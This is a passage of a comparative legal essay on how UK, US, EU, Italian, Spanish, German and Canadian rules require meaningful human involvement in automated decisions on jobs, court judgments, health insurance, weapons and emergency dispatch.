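A British company therefore risks less than a German one if it admits that its software makes the decisions, and has less reason to employ someone to pretend to make them. But the people affected lose the protection of the prohibition, and have to contest decisions that the company might have had no right to make in the EU.

The Act contains two further tests for public bodies. The test for the police and other law enforcement authorities uses the same phrase about meaningful involvement, but covers only decisions with adverse effects. These authorities may dispense with the safeguards when necessary, for instance to avoid prejudicing an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as they reasonably can. A human may therefore review a decision about a suspect without the suspect ever learning that a machine made it.

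The test for the intelligence services is much weaker. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision therefore falls outside the rule if an officer could have intervened, even if that officer never has. Uber would probably have won under that test, since its staff had the opportunity to reject the software's findings.

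### California: sole and primary reliance

California's No Robo Bosses Act (Senate Bill 947) addresses token human review by regulating two degrees of reliance on automated systems that employers use to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect in July 2027. Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's sponsor, explains in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) that employers may not rely solely on such a system for these decisions. *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026) reports that if the system was the primary evaluator, a person must review and corroborate the decision. In that case, employers must also notify workers and give them access to data, according to the law firm CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026).

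The rule on primary reliance resembles the word "predominantly", which the European Parliament tried unsuccessfully to add to Article 22, but California regulates such reliance without prohibiting it. Corroboration, in the ordinary sense, requires support from another source. If a warehouse system reports that a packer works too slowly and recommends dismissal, a manager cannot corroborate the report by rereading it. She would have to check something else, such as the maintenance log, which might show that the packer's conveyor kept breaking down.

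It is hard to say where primary reliance begins. An employer can describe the system as one source among several and claim that its manager formed her own view, in which case neither rule applies. A worker who doubts this has the same problem as the Uber drivers, because the employer holds the evidence.

California's privacy regulations cover hiring, which Senate Bill 947 does not. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes these rules, which take effect on 1 January 2027 and apply to technology that makes a significant decision without "human involvement". To meet that standard, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, must analyse it along with any other relevant information, and must have authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. This definition is more specific than the UK's wording. The rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds,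 such as annual revenue of about $28 million or the personal information of 100,000 consumers or households.

### Colorado: presuming that the output mattered

Whether Colorado's law applies depends on the machine's influence on a decision, whether or not a person took part. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which became law on 14 May 2026, replaced a 2024 AI act that had never taken effect. It covers technology whose output people use to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual, if the output "materially influences" a consequential decision. Consequential decisions include those on jobs, education, housing, loans, insurance, health care and essential public services.

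An output materially influences a decision if it is more than a negligible (*de minimis*) factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The Colorado law can therefore cover genuine advice, which Article 22 would not. The consequences are milder than under Article 22. A company may use the system but must notify people in advance. If the result is adverse, it must describe the system's role within 30 days and offer a way to correct wrong data. It must also offer human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

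Nobody can observe directly whether a ranking influenced a recruiter. The Attorney General's office therefore suggested a presumption in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in August. It would presume material influence if an output, such as a rank, score or recommendation, meets three conditions:

- It concerns the individual who is the subject of the decision.
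- The decision-maker reviewed it before or while deciding, or someone used it to screen the data that the decision-maker saw.
- It is consistent with the outcome.

The company could rebut the presumption by showing that the output was only a *de minimis* factor. The Department proposed two versions of this defence and asked for comments.

Under Standard 1, a factor is *de minimis* only if its impact was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". The company could show that the decision-maker recorded an independent judgement before receiving the output, or applied a documented and consistent cut-off, such as a minimum grade average. It could also offer other persuasive evidence of independent judgement. The Department's remaining examples, that the decision-maker never saw the output or decided against it, add little because the presumption would not arise in most such cases.

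Standard 2 treats a factor as *de minimis* if it was not a "substantial factor". The output may have had some weight, as long as independent factors played a significantly larger role. Relevant evidence may show that:

- the decision-maker independently reviewed or analysed substantial, relevant information other than the output;
- the outcome was consistent with that information;
- the decision-maker had authority to decide on the basis of that review;
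- the decision-maker understood the subject well enough to review the information.

Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog on data privacy, concludes that a company would find Standard 2 easier to meet. The Department apparently chose that standard. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) welcomes its adoption in an interim draft of 6 October. According to the Chamber, that draft also accepts consistently applied cut-offs and other evidence from the time of the decision.

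This choice does not fit the statute well. A recruiter might rely mostly on applicants' work histories but use a program's ranking to settle close cases. The work histories would play a much larger role overall, so the company might rebut the presumption under Standard 2. But the ranking would hardly be negligible for an applicant who lost a close case.

The Chamber would weaken the presumption further by removing the condition that the output be consistent with the outcome. It argues that this condition confuses correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer may independently reach the same conclusion as an accurate tool. That is true, and it will happen more often with better tools and reviewers. But agreement between them is one of the few signs an outsider can see, while the company knows how its reviewer worked and can produce the evidence. The privacy group EPIC and two other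 organisations object for the opposite reason. EPIC's counsel told the Department that many of the draft rules would let companies continue to avoid responsibility for harm.

The statute also leaves a gap for tools that do not rank people, because it excludes those that a person uses solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review. A language model that reduces each application to three lines may fall under this exclusion, even though its omissions can affect the result. The Department's draft narrows the gap a little by treating any "opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion" as an inference that can trigger the presumption. Under the draft, a company could not easily claim that its tool only organised information if the summary called an applicant unreliable.

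The Department held its public hearing on 26 October 2026, while the rules were still in draft. The statute requires the Attorney General to adopt rules on disclosures and consumer rights by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect. Rules on material influence are optional. If the final version omitted the presumption, the two requirements in the statute would still apply, but an investigator would have to prove influence without it.

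A court order also prevents enforcement for now. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 to block the earlier AI act on constitutional grounds, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. The *Minute Order* (2026) issued on 27 April by the US District Court for the District of Colorado bars the Colorado Attorney General, with his agreement, from starting any investigation or other enforcement. The order also covers any replacement law enacted in the same legislative session, including Senate Bill 26-189. The Attorney General cannot pursue violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on any motion by xAI for a preliminary injunction. xAI has until 28 days after the final adoption of the rules to file one.

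Even if the Attorney General adopts the rules on the last day of 2026, xAI can wait until late January to file, and the court then needs time to decide. Companies will have duties from 1 January that nobody can enforce under this law, because the statute gives enforcement to the Attorney General alone and creates no new right for individuals to sue. Existing laws against discrimination still apply.

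### One ranked list under four laws

The recruiter with 200 applicants would have the most difficulty in the EU. Her 150 rejections are decisions with a significant effect because they end those applicants' chances of getting the job. She chose the cutoff of 50 but had no influence on who fell below it, so under the data protection authorities' interpretation, each rejection was solely automated. The ranking did not decide the outcome for the top 50, who still have an interview. If an outside firm had calculated the scores for the company, as SCHUFA does for banks, Article 22 could apply to that firm as well.

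The exceptions are unlikely to help her employer. Reading 200 applications at three minutes each takes ten hours, which is tedious but possible, so the company can hardly argue that automation is necessary. Consent is doubtful too, since applicants may fear that they won't get the job if they refuse. Unless a national law authorises the practice, the rejections are unlawful, even if none of the 150 complains.

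In the UK, the recruiter's involvement would not be meaningful either, and the program's use of profiling is a further reason to think so. But the company could reject the 150 this way if it informed them and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. If an applicant mentioned a disability and the program took that into account, the company would need explicit consent or a legal basis that serves a substantial public interest.

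California's Senate Bill 947 would not apply, because the applicants are not yet employees. If the list had ranked 200 workers and the company had dismissed the bottom 150 solely because of their rank, the company would have broken the law. Under the state's privacy rules, the recruiter fails the second part of the test because she considered only the ranking. A large enough company would have to tell applicants about the software in advance and give them information about its use on request. It would normally also have to offer an opt-out or a human appeal. Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for hiring tools that assess only ability to do the job and do not unlawfully discriminate.

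Colorado's draft presumption fits this case exactly, because the ranking concerned each applicant, and the recruiter looked at it and rejected the people it placed low. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips, in *Colorado releases proposed rulebook for AI assisted hiring and employment decisions*, reaches the same result for a recruiter who hires from the top of such a list. The company could not defend itself by pointing to its fixed cut-off at 50, because it applied the cut-off to the program's ranking. It would have to give the 150 a description of the software's role, though the Attorney General could not currently pursue it for failing to do so.

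Now suppose the recruiter sees the ranking, reads all 200 applications carefully and still rejects the same 150. If she had the authority and knowledge to depart from the ranking, the decisions are probably hers under EU and UK law and California's privacy rules. In Colorado, the company could use her reading to rebut the presumption under Standard 2. Standard 1 would be harder to satisfy because she saw the ranking before forming a view, so the company would need other persuasive evidence that she judged independently.

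A busy recruiter is more likely to read only the files near the cutoff, such as those ranked 41 to 60. She might move a few people up or down, and could honestly say she had reviewed the list. But the EU and UK tests apply to the decision about each person, not the list as a whole. Nobody has looked at the 140 applicants ranked 61 to 200, so their rejections remain solely automated.

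## Decisions that the law reserves to people

The laws in the recruiter's case cover many kinds of significant decision, and whether they apply depends on how much a person contributed. Other rules specify in advance who must decide, and some reserve decisions for the holder of an office, such as a judge or a doctor. German law prohibits fully automating decisions that involve discretion, and Canada's government requires a person to make the final decision when the effects on people are most serious. The United States and China have issued a joint statement on human control of nuclear weapons, where nobody can undo a mistake. The wording of these rules determines whether a person must work through the decision or only take responsibility for the result.

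### Judges, doctors and officials in Italy

The Italian Parliament's *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (2025), in force since 10 October 2025, reserves decisions to the holders of particular offices. Article 15 concerns the courts. Under it, every decision on interpreting and applying the law, evaluating facts and evidence, or adopting judicial measures is "always reserved to the magistrate", a term that in Italy includes public prosecutors as well as judges. Rivacrugnola (2026) calls this an explicit *riserva di umanità*, the Italian equivalent of Ponce Solé's *reserva de humanidad*.

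Article 15 therefore reserves the evaluation of evidence to magistrates, as well as the final decision. If a system rejected a witness's account and left the judge to work out the legal consequences, the judge would still decide the outcome, but the system would have evaluated evidence, which the article does not allow.

AI may still help organise court services, simplify judicial work and carry out ancillary administrative tasks, under rules set by the justice ministry. Until the EU's AI Act is fully implemented, the ministry must also authorise any trial or use of AI in the ordinary courts. Article 15 does not settle whether "simplification of judicial work" includes drafting judgments. Campo and Gaston (2026) sort the tasks of Italian judges' assistants by how far AI can take them over. They class legal reasoning on complex cases and critical assessment of an algorithm's output as impossible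 to automate.

In medicine, Article 7 allows AI to support prevention, diagnosis, treatment and the choice of therapy, but the decision is "always left to" members of the medical profession. The law also sets up a national AI platform that gives doctors "non-binding suggestions". Patients have a right to know that AI is in use. Article 7 does not break the doctor's decision into steps, as Article 15 does for magistrates, or specify what a doctor must check before following a suggestion.

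Under Article 14, public administrations may use AI only to support their decisions, and must respect the decision-making power of the person "who remains solely responsible" for the outcome. They must also make sure people can find out how the system works and trace its use. With this article, Parliament put the non-exclusivity rule from the teacher cases into statute.

But the article might not have helped those teachers. Law 132 uses the AI Act's definition of an AI system, which covers machines that infer from their input how to produce an output. The ministry's transfer software apparently only followed rules written by people, and a program like that probably falls outside the definition. Teachers in the same position today would still have to rely on the case law and the GDPR.

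None of the three articles contains a penalty. Under Article 3, the law creates no obligations for AI systems beyond those in the AI Act. Administrations must carry out Article 14 with the staff and money they already have. Anyone who suspects that a machine made a reserved decision has to use ordinary remedies, such as appealing a judgment. In *Il legislatore italiano dinanzi all’IA nel cd. “dominio Giustizia”*, Galgani (2026) questions whether the law can really govern AI use in the courts, especially in criminal trials, and finds deep uncertainty about how to interpret and apply it.

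### Spain's instruction to judges

The *Instrucción 2/2026* (2026) of the Consejo General del Poder Judicial, which governs the Spanish judiciary, has since 30 January 2026 required "real, conscious and effective" human control whenever judges use AI in their judicial work. AI may not replace them in making decisions, assessing facts and evidence, or interpreting and applying the law, and judges bear "full and exclusive" responsibility for the result.

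Judges may use AI to search for legislation and case law, organise case documents, and prepare outlines and summaries. They may use only systems supplied by the Consejo or by the authorities that run the courts, and the Consejo audits the systems those authorities supply. As an exception, a judge may use another tool, such as a commercial chatbot, for study or preparation if all the information comes from public sources, but may never enter data from a case.

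The instruction also allows AI to draft judgments. When the Consejo adopted the instruction, Spanish authorities were already developing systems to do this, including one for the commercial courts. Under a 2023 decree-law, such a draft has no effect until the competent authority validates it, but the decree-law doesn't specify how carefully the authority must review the draft. The Consejo filled that gap by requiring the judge to give the draft a "personal, complete and critical" review. The system may produce a draft only when the judge wants one, and the judge must be free to change all of it.

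A judge who breaks these rules may face liability under the Organic Law of the Judiciary, which governs judges' duties and discipline. The Italian articles contain no such sanction.

The Consejo's provision that AI drafts shall never count as automated decisions is less convincing. It is reasonable when a judge has properly reviewed the draft, but if she signs it unread, the decision is still, in effect, automated. A judicial council also cannot alter the GDPR, and where the GDPR applies, the test is still whether a person was meaningfully involved.

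The Court of Justice of the European Union took a similar position two days before the Consejo did. Its *Carta ética en materia de inteligencia artificial* (2026), adopted on 26 January, refers to "full control" of judicial proceedings. In *Ethics, Law and perception of Justice in the European digital environment*, Jerez Delgado (2026) analyses judges' use of AI mainly under the AI Act and finds that the Spanish instruction supports her account.

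### Denials of care in California

Health insurers often check whether a treatment is medically necessary before paying for it, a process known as utilization review. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), only a licensed physician or other licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues may decide whether care is medically necessary. An AI system or other software tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity.

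California already had a rule of this kind, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The older text said that "no individual" other than a licensed professional could deny or modify a request. A computer program is not an individual, so this left doubt about whether one could make these decisions, and the new law makes clear that it cannot. The law followed class actions against UnitedHealthcare and other large insurers over their use of AI to deny claims, according to the Mountain View Voice, a local newspaper. The bill's sponsor, Senator Josh Becker, argued that an algorithm cannot fully understand a patient's medical history or needs.

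The ban deliberately covers only decisions that harm the patient. Software can apparently still approve a request by itself. The sentence about determinations of medical necessity refers back to the older rule, which restricts only denials and modifications, though the sentence itself could be read to include approvals. An automated approval might result in payment for unnecessary treatment, but it does not leave a sick person without care.

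The word "delay" is harder to apply. If software approves simple requests at once and sends the rest to a doctor, patients in the second group wait because of the software. The statute gives insurers up to five business days for most requests, and 72 hours when a patient faces a serious and imminent threat. A sensible reading would allow software to sort requests within those limits, since the doctor could not review them otherwise.

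California also requires the clinician to review and consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the individual circumstances. If she denies the request, the insurer must give the treating doctor the clinician's name and direct telephone number. This discourages token review better than a general requirement for human involvement, because a doctor who disagrees can call the clinician and find out whether she knows the case.

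Insurers may use software to assist the reviewing clinician if the software does not rely solely on data about groups of patients and is open to inspection by regulators. The regulator can fine an insurer for each failure to comply, and a wilful violation by a health care service plan, the most common type of health insurer in California, is a crime.

A Colorado bill would let AI speed up approvals but require a clinician to review denials. This is weaker than California's requirement, since a clinician can review a denial that a machine has already made. A Minnesota bill would require the physician to attest in writing that nobody used AI in the review. This would prevent AI from influencing the physician, but would also prevent the physician from using it to find evidence she had missed.

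### Discretion in German law

In Germany, the general rule on whether a public authority may fully automate a decision depends on the type of power involved, whoever holds it. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, as reproduced in LexMea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, lets an authority issue an administrative act "entirely by automatic equipment" only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion (*Ermessen*) nor a margin of assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*). An authority has a margin of assessment if courts largely accept its judgement on whether a legal standard is met, as with marks in a state examination.

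The section has been in force since 1 January 2017, according to Ludwigs and Velling in *Vollautomatisierte Verwaltungsakte im deutschen Recht*. It does not authorise any particular automated procedure, so legislators have to do that in other provisions. Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, for example, allows regional broadcasters to issue fully automated notices about the fee that German households pay for public broadcasting, again only where the broadcasters have no discretion or margin of assessment.

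Lawyers can apply the test in section 35a by reading the statute that grants the power, without studying how officials work. But the test sorts decisions by their legal structure, which is a poor guide to how much they matter. German authorities must withdraw a driving licence once its holder has eight penalty points. Because they have no discretion, Parliament could authorise a machine to withdraw the licence, even from a driver who needs it for work. An official who may waive a small late fee does have discretion, so section 35a does not let a machine make that decision.

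Section 35a also restricts only full automation. AI may prepare a discretionary decision, and the section does not specify how much the official must then do. It contains no penalty, but an act issued in breach of it is unlawful, and the person affected can challenge it in court. Parliament can make exceptions by statute, because section 35a is itself only a statute.

Austria is considering a more permissive approach. A 2026 ministerial draft published by the Austrian Parliament would add a legal basis for fully automated written decisions to the country's general law on administrative procedure. The ministry wants to make it easier to pay benefits without an application, as Austria already does with some family allowances.

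### Impact levels in Canada

Canada's federal government classifies systems by their effects. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must complete an impact assessment before it puts a system into use. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risks and 41 about measures to reduce them. The answers place the system at one of four levels:

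- **Level I:** little or no impact, usually reversible and brief.
- **Level II:** moderate impact, likely to be reversible and short-term.
- **Level III:** high impact, often ongoing and difficult to reverse.
- **Level IV:** very high impact, often irreversible and perpetual.

In the 2023 version of the directive, systems at the two lower levels may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, people must be able to intervene at specific points, and "the final decision must be made by a human." A level III system also needs approval from the department's most senior official, and a level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

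According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, about 97 federal institutions have to comply with the directive, but the tax agency and the armed forces do not. The directive also exempts national security systems, though the government encourages departments to follow as much of it as they can. It doesn't cover simple programs that apply a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18.

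The guide applies the directive to systems that only give an officer a score, summary or recommendation, even if the officer makes the final decision. Because a Canadian department must assess the system and tell people about it either way, it has less reason than a European company to exaggerate its staff's involvement.

Sorting by impact avoids the German problem with driving licences, but it creates others. The official in charge of the programme is responsible for completing the assessment, and may want the system to go ahead. The impact level is also set for the whole system, not for each case. If a system wrongly stops a monthly benefit, the department can usually repay the money, which suggests a low level. But a recipient might lose her home before she is repaid. That harm is much harder to reverse, and the rules would not have required a human to decide her case.

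The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed amendments that kept the human final decision at levels III and IV. People would also have to review the system's decisions or recommendations "for accuracy and appropriateness" and be able to override them. Departments would have to record overrides and use them to find faults. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025 (Government of Canada, *Progress on AI in government*).

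The directive binds departments as an internal policy. Under the 2023 version, the Treasury Board can respond to a breach with any measure the Financial Administration Act allows, with separate consequences for institutions and individual officials. The 2024 draft left out the section on consequences.

### Weapons and irreversible decisions

Canada's highest level covers irreversible harm, but the directive does not apply to the armed forces, whose decisions are the clearest examples of those that can cause such harm. According to the White House, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. It was the first time the two countries had jointly taken this position.

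The statement is a political commitment by two leaders, not a treaty, and it provides for no inspections or penalties. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so either country may still use AI to detect missiles, analyse intelligence or suggest targets. Petrov had to judge a false alarm raised by computers, and the statement would not prevent an AI system from raising another. A president with a few minutes to respond might have little information beyond the system's report.

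The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of national policy, was broader in this respect. It committed the country to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends human involvement to the evidence the president relies on, as Article 15 does for Italian judges.

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 sets a looser standard for conventional weapons. The version issued in January 2023 requires the department to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person need not approve each target, because the directive permits autonomous weapons, which it defines as those that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator.

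In most cases, senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before development and again before the military deploys it. The directive exempts some systems, including supervised ones that defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. In 2018 the US government said at a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons that "appropriate" is a flexible term, because no single level of human judgement suits every situation. It added that human judgement over the use of force does not require manual control of the weapon.

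The directive binds the department's own staff and sets no specific penalty for too little human judgement, though people who use the weapons must still obey the law of war, which has its own penalties. Canada's rule for officials making level III decisions on benefits is still firmer than the United States' rule for officers using autonomous weapons. One reason is that a person cannot approve every shot against incoming missiles in time.

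### Three ways to word a reservation

The phrase "reserved to" in Article 15 of the Italian law specifies who must perform an act. A judge who lets an AI system evaluate the evidence breaks the rule, even if the system does it well and the judge later accepts the blame. California's rule on medical necessity works the same way, and is easier to enforce because it lists what the clinician must consider.

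The phrase "remains responsible for" in Article 14 determines who answers for the result. An official who signs 300 refusals without reading them complies with that phrase, because he remains responsible for every one. He could still violate the rest of the sentence, which limits AI to a supporting role and protects the person's power to decide. If a court gave those words little weight, the article would only determine who is to blame.

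The word "solely" increases this risk. Read literally, it could make an official the only person answerable for a fault that the software company built into the system, as in Elish's account of the moral crumple zone. A narrower reading, that nobody may attribute the decision to the machine, makes better sense of the article because the official did not design the system and may have had no say in buying it.

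The standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires some human judgement but lets the military decide how much. A commander might exercise it hours before an attack, by choosing the area and period in which a weapon may strike. The standard doesn't specify who must act on each target or who is accountable for attacking it. It can cover both a ship's missile defences and a strike in a city, which a fixed rule would struggle to do. But because it sets no minimum, an outsider can hardly ever show that there was too little judgement.

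The Spanish instruction combines the first two approaches. Judges must make the decisions themselves, and they alone are responsible for those decisions. The instruction also sets a standard of review, which Article 15 lacks. A judge therefore cannot comply just by signing or by declaring that she takes responsibility.

### A judge who signs an AI-drafted judgment

Suppose a landlord sues a tenant for three months' rent. The tenant testifies that he paid in cash. After the hearing, the judge asks the court's approved AI system for a draft judgment. The draft rejects the tenant's account, orders him to pay and gives reasons. The judge corrects a date, softens two sentences and signs it.

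Under Article 15 of the Italian law, only the judge may decide whether to believe the tenant. If she disbelieved him at the hearing and then checked that the draft set out her own view of the evidence, she made the decision, and her edits were light because the draft was good. If she formed no view and accepted the draft because it sounded plausible, the system evaluated the evidence for her. She then broke the rule, even though she signed the judgment and might have reached the same result herself.

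The Spanish rules lead to the same results in these two cases, but they let a disciplinary body ask more specific questions about whether the judge reviewed the draft herself, reviewed all of it, and was prepared to reject it. If she had pasted the tenant's testimony into a commercial chatbot instead of using the approved system, she would have broken the rules no matter how carefully she read the answer.

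The case is harder when a judge has no firm view after the hearing, reads the draft before going back to the evidence, and is persuaded by it. Her review may have been personal and complete, but the draft shaped how she read the file. The Spanish instruction forbids judges to use AI results that "directly or indirectly" condition their freedom of judgement. It also expressly allows drafts, and any draft a judge reads may influence her, so the ban must cover only some kinds of influence, such as influence that she does not test against the evidence.

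She could reduce this influence by noting her findings before asking for the draft. One of the proposed Colorado standards would give companies credit for doing this. Spain's rule allows a draft to appear only when the judge wants one, so a judge can work in this order but does not have to.

The number of edits is a poor test in all these cases, because a judge can rewrite every sentence without checking a single fact, or check everything and find nothing to change. The Italian law does use a quantitative test for lawyers and other professionals, whose own intellectual work must predominate over the AI's contribution. But Parliament reserved every decision to judges in their own work, so a judge who did nine-tenths of it would still break the rule if the system decided whether to believe the tenant.

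Drafting help becomes delegation when the system settles a question that the judge has not answered herself. Listing the parties and hearing dates does not settle anything in dispute, but summarising the testimony can. If the judge relies on a summary that leaves out the tenant's remark that a neighbour saw him pay, she never considers evidence that might have changed the outcome. Both countries' rules reserve the assessment of evidence to her, so she has to return to the record on any point that matters, even though Spain allows the summary itself.

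Suppose a judge has decided against a tenant and asks an AI system only to write the reasons. The draft may interpret tenancy law in a way she has never considered. The law reserves the interpretation to her as well as the result, so she has to work through the argument before adopting it. Judges sometimes discover while writing their own reasons that they cannot justify the result they had in mind, and a judge who receives a fluent draft may not notice the problem.

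Judges have long signed drafts written by their assistants without being thought to have delegated the decision, and a judge who reviews an AI draft as thoroughly delegates no more. Unlike an AI system, however, an assistant is employed by the court, can attend the hearing and can be disciplined for a dishonest draft. One system may also write drafts for hundreds of judges, spreading the same doubtful interpretation through the courts before an appeal corrects it. In *Inteligencia Artificial, Justicia y Estado de Derecho*, Perich Sene and Sanchez Perez (2026) include among the main risks of AI in the courts the "fossilization" of legal doctrine and "moral outsourcing", which dilutes responsibility for decisions.

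The tenant would have trouble proving any of this, because he sees only the signed judgment. Spain requires that the systems its judges use have traceable operations, so records might show that the judge signed three minutes after the draft appeared. Article 15 contains no such requirement, and Article 14 imposes its duty of traceability on public administrations. Neither the Spanish instruction nor Article 15 makes a judgment void because the judge delegated it. The tenant would probably have to appeal on ordinary grounds, for instance that the court ignored the neighbour's evidence, and he could win without anyone establishing whether the judge had delegated the decision.

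## What the human must be able to do: override, stop and review

A judge in Italy or Spain has to make the decision herself. Other rules let a system produce the result but require that a person can change it. The EU's AI Act requires that a person can step in while a high-risk system is running. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that a system is high-risk if it forms part of certain regulated products or if its intended use falls within one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. The GDPR, UK law and Colorado's new statute let people ask for a human to review the result afterwards.

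### The five abilities in Article 14

The AI Act requires the provider, the company that develops or markets a high-risk system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use (consolidated text of July 2026, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*). The oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses it), or do both. The overseers must be able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

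An emergency call centre can illustrate all five, because systems that rank emergency calls are high-risk under the Act. Suppose software analyses each call and gives it a priority, and ambulances go out in order of priority unless a dispatcher intervenes.

The dispatcher must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it well enough to notice faults. If the software often misses strokes when callers speak a regional dialect, she needs to know that before such a call comes in. She also needs to see results across many calls, since a faulty update may show up only as an unusual drop in the number of calls rated urgent.

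The human overseer must be able "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even against other evidence. This requirement is modest because people can know about the tendency and still give in to it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act concentrates on providers and so deals poorly with two causes of the bias, design and context. A provider can put a warning on the screen but cannot control a manager who rewards dispatchers for clearing calls quickly.

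An emergency dispatcher must be able to interpret the system's output correctly. A score of 0.3 might mean a 30 per cent chance that the caller's life is in danger, or it might place the call in the lower third of those waiting. A dispatcher who mistakes the first meaning for the second could leave a dying patient in the queue.

She must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A general power to change the settings next month would not be enough, and in practice neither would an override that needs a code from a supervisor who is away. Reversing an output is less useful here than overriding it, because the delay remains if an ambulance has already driven the wrong way for ten minutes.

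Finally, she must be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". A call centre must keep handling calls after the system stops, so a safe state would have to include handing the waiting calls to dispatchers who can still rank them by hand. The button is useful only if the centre keeps enough trained people to do that.

It is much harder for an inspector to check that oversight is effective than to check that a stop button exists and works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional tests of compliance with Article 14, such as checklists based on technical standards, cannot easily establish whether overseers remain aware of their own bias. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already have similar but less specific requirements for human involvement.

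### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces. Suppose a railway company lawfully uses cameras to look for people it has banned from its trains, and the system matches a passenger to the list. The company may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The word "separately" matters because a guard who can see that a colleague has already confirmed the match may simply agree.

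The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This is a large exception, and a false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border.

The European Commission's *Article 26* covers part of the gap by barring police who run such a system on recorded material from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on its output. They also need authorisation from a court or an administrative authority, in advance or within 48 hours, when they use it to search for a particular suspect or convicted person. This requirement does not apply when they are making a first identification from objective facts linked to the offence. Neither safeguard requires a second officer to check the match.

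### The deployer's part

A well-designed override does little good if the person at the screen doesn't know when to use it. Article 26 therefore requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". In the call centre, competence would include recognising the signs of a stroke, and training would cover this software's faults. Authority would let the dispatcher send an ambulance against the ranking without asking anyone.

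The Act leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources. It does not set a maximum number of calls per dispatcher or a minimum time per call. A regulator could argue that a dispatcher with four seconds per call lacks the necessary support, but would have to support that argument with the facts of the case.

The deployer must also monitor the system itself. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use. The deployer's duty matters because a dispatcher can correct the mistakes she notices, but she probably can't suspend the software across the whole centre for a week. None of these duties will apply before December 2027 because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems.

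### Approving every case or watching the system

Except in the biometric cases, Article 14 does not require the dispatcher to approve each priority. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, give reasons to doubt that requiring a human signature on every call, as a patients' group might want, would make patients safer.

Baum and Laux distinguish two causal roles a person can have in a decision process. The role is constitutive, or "in the loop", if the process cannot produce a decision without the person. It is corrective, or "on the loop", if the process produces a decision by default and the person can prevent or change it.

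A small change in the software can switch a human's role between approving decisions and vetoing them. On a well-known scale of automation, a computer that carries out a suggestion "if the human approves" sits one level below a computer that allows a short time for a veto before it acts. If the dispatcher has left her desk, only the second computer will send the ambulance.

Baum and Laux start with an official who clicks "approve" on every case without judging any of them, and who therefore protects nobody, even though each decision requires that click. In their view, such an official can satisfy the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act requires an effective overseer. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor the system and intervene in order to reduce its risks substantially. An overseer need not handle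 most cases. They conclude that well-organised monitoring may protect people better than the approval that Article 22 appears to demand.

They also see a conflict between approving cases and overseeing the system. Someone who has to act before the process can continue is part of that process, and may lack the distance to criticise it. For example, an official whose approvals keep the queue moving has a reason not to find fault with the program that fills it. Where the person who approves the cases is the only one who could plausibly oversee the system, Baum and Laux suggest that someone independent at another level review the overall pattern of results. The software could also show the frontline worker where her judgement departs from an independent benchmark.

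The argument is sound as a warning, but it compares a careless approver with a careful monitor. European data protection authorities and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal have refused to accept token approval under Article 22. Monitors can be careless too, as Baum and Laux acknowledge, citing a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge on the "ironies of automation". People who only monitor must stay alert without the engagement and practice that come from doing the work, so automation can make the remaining human job harder.

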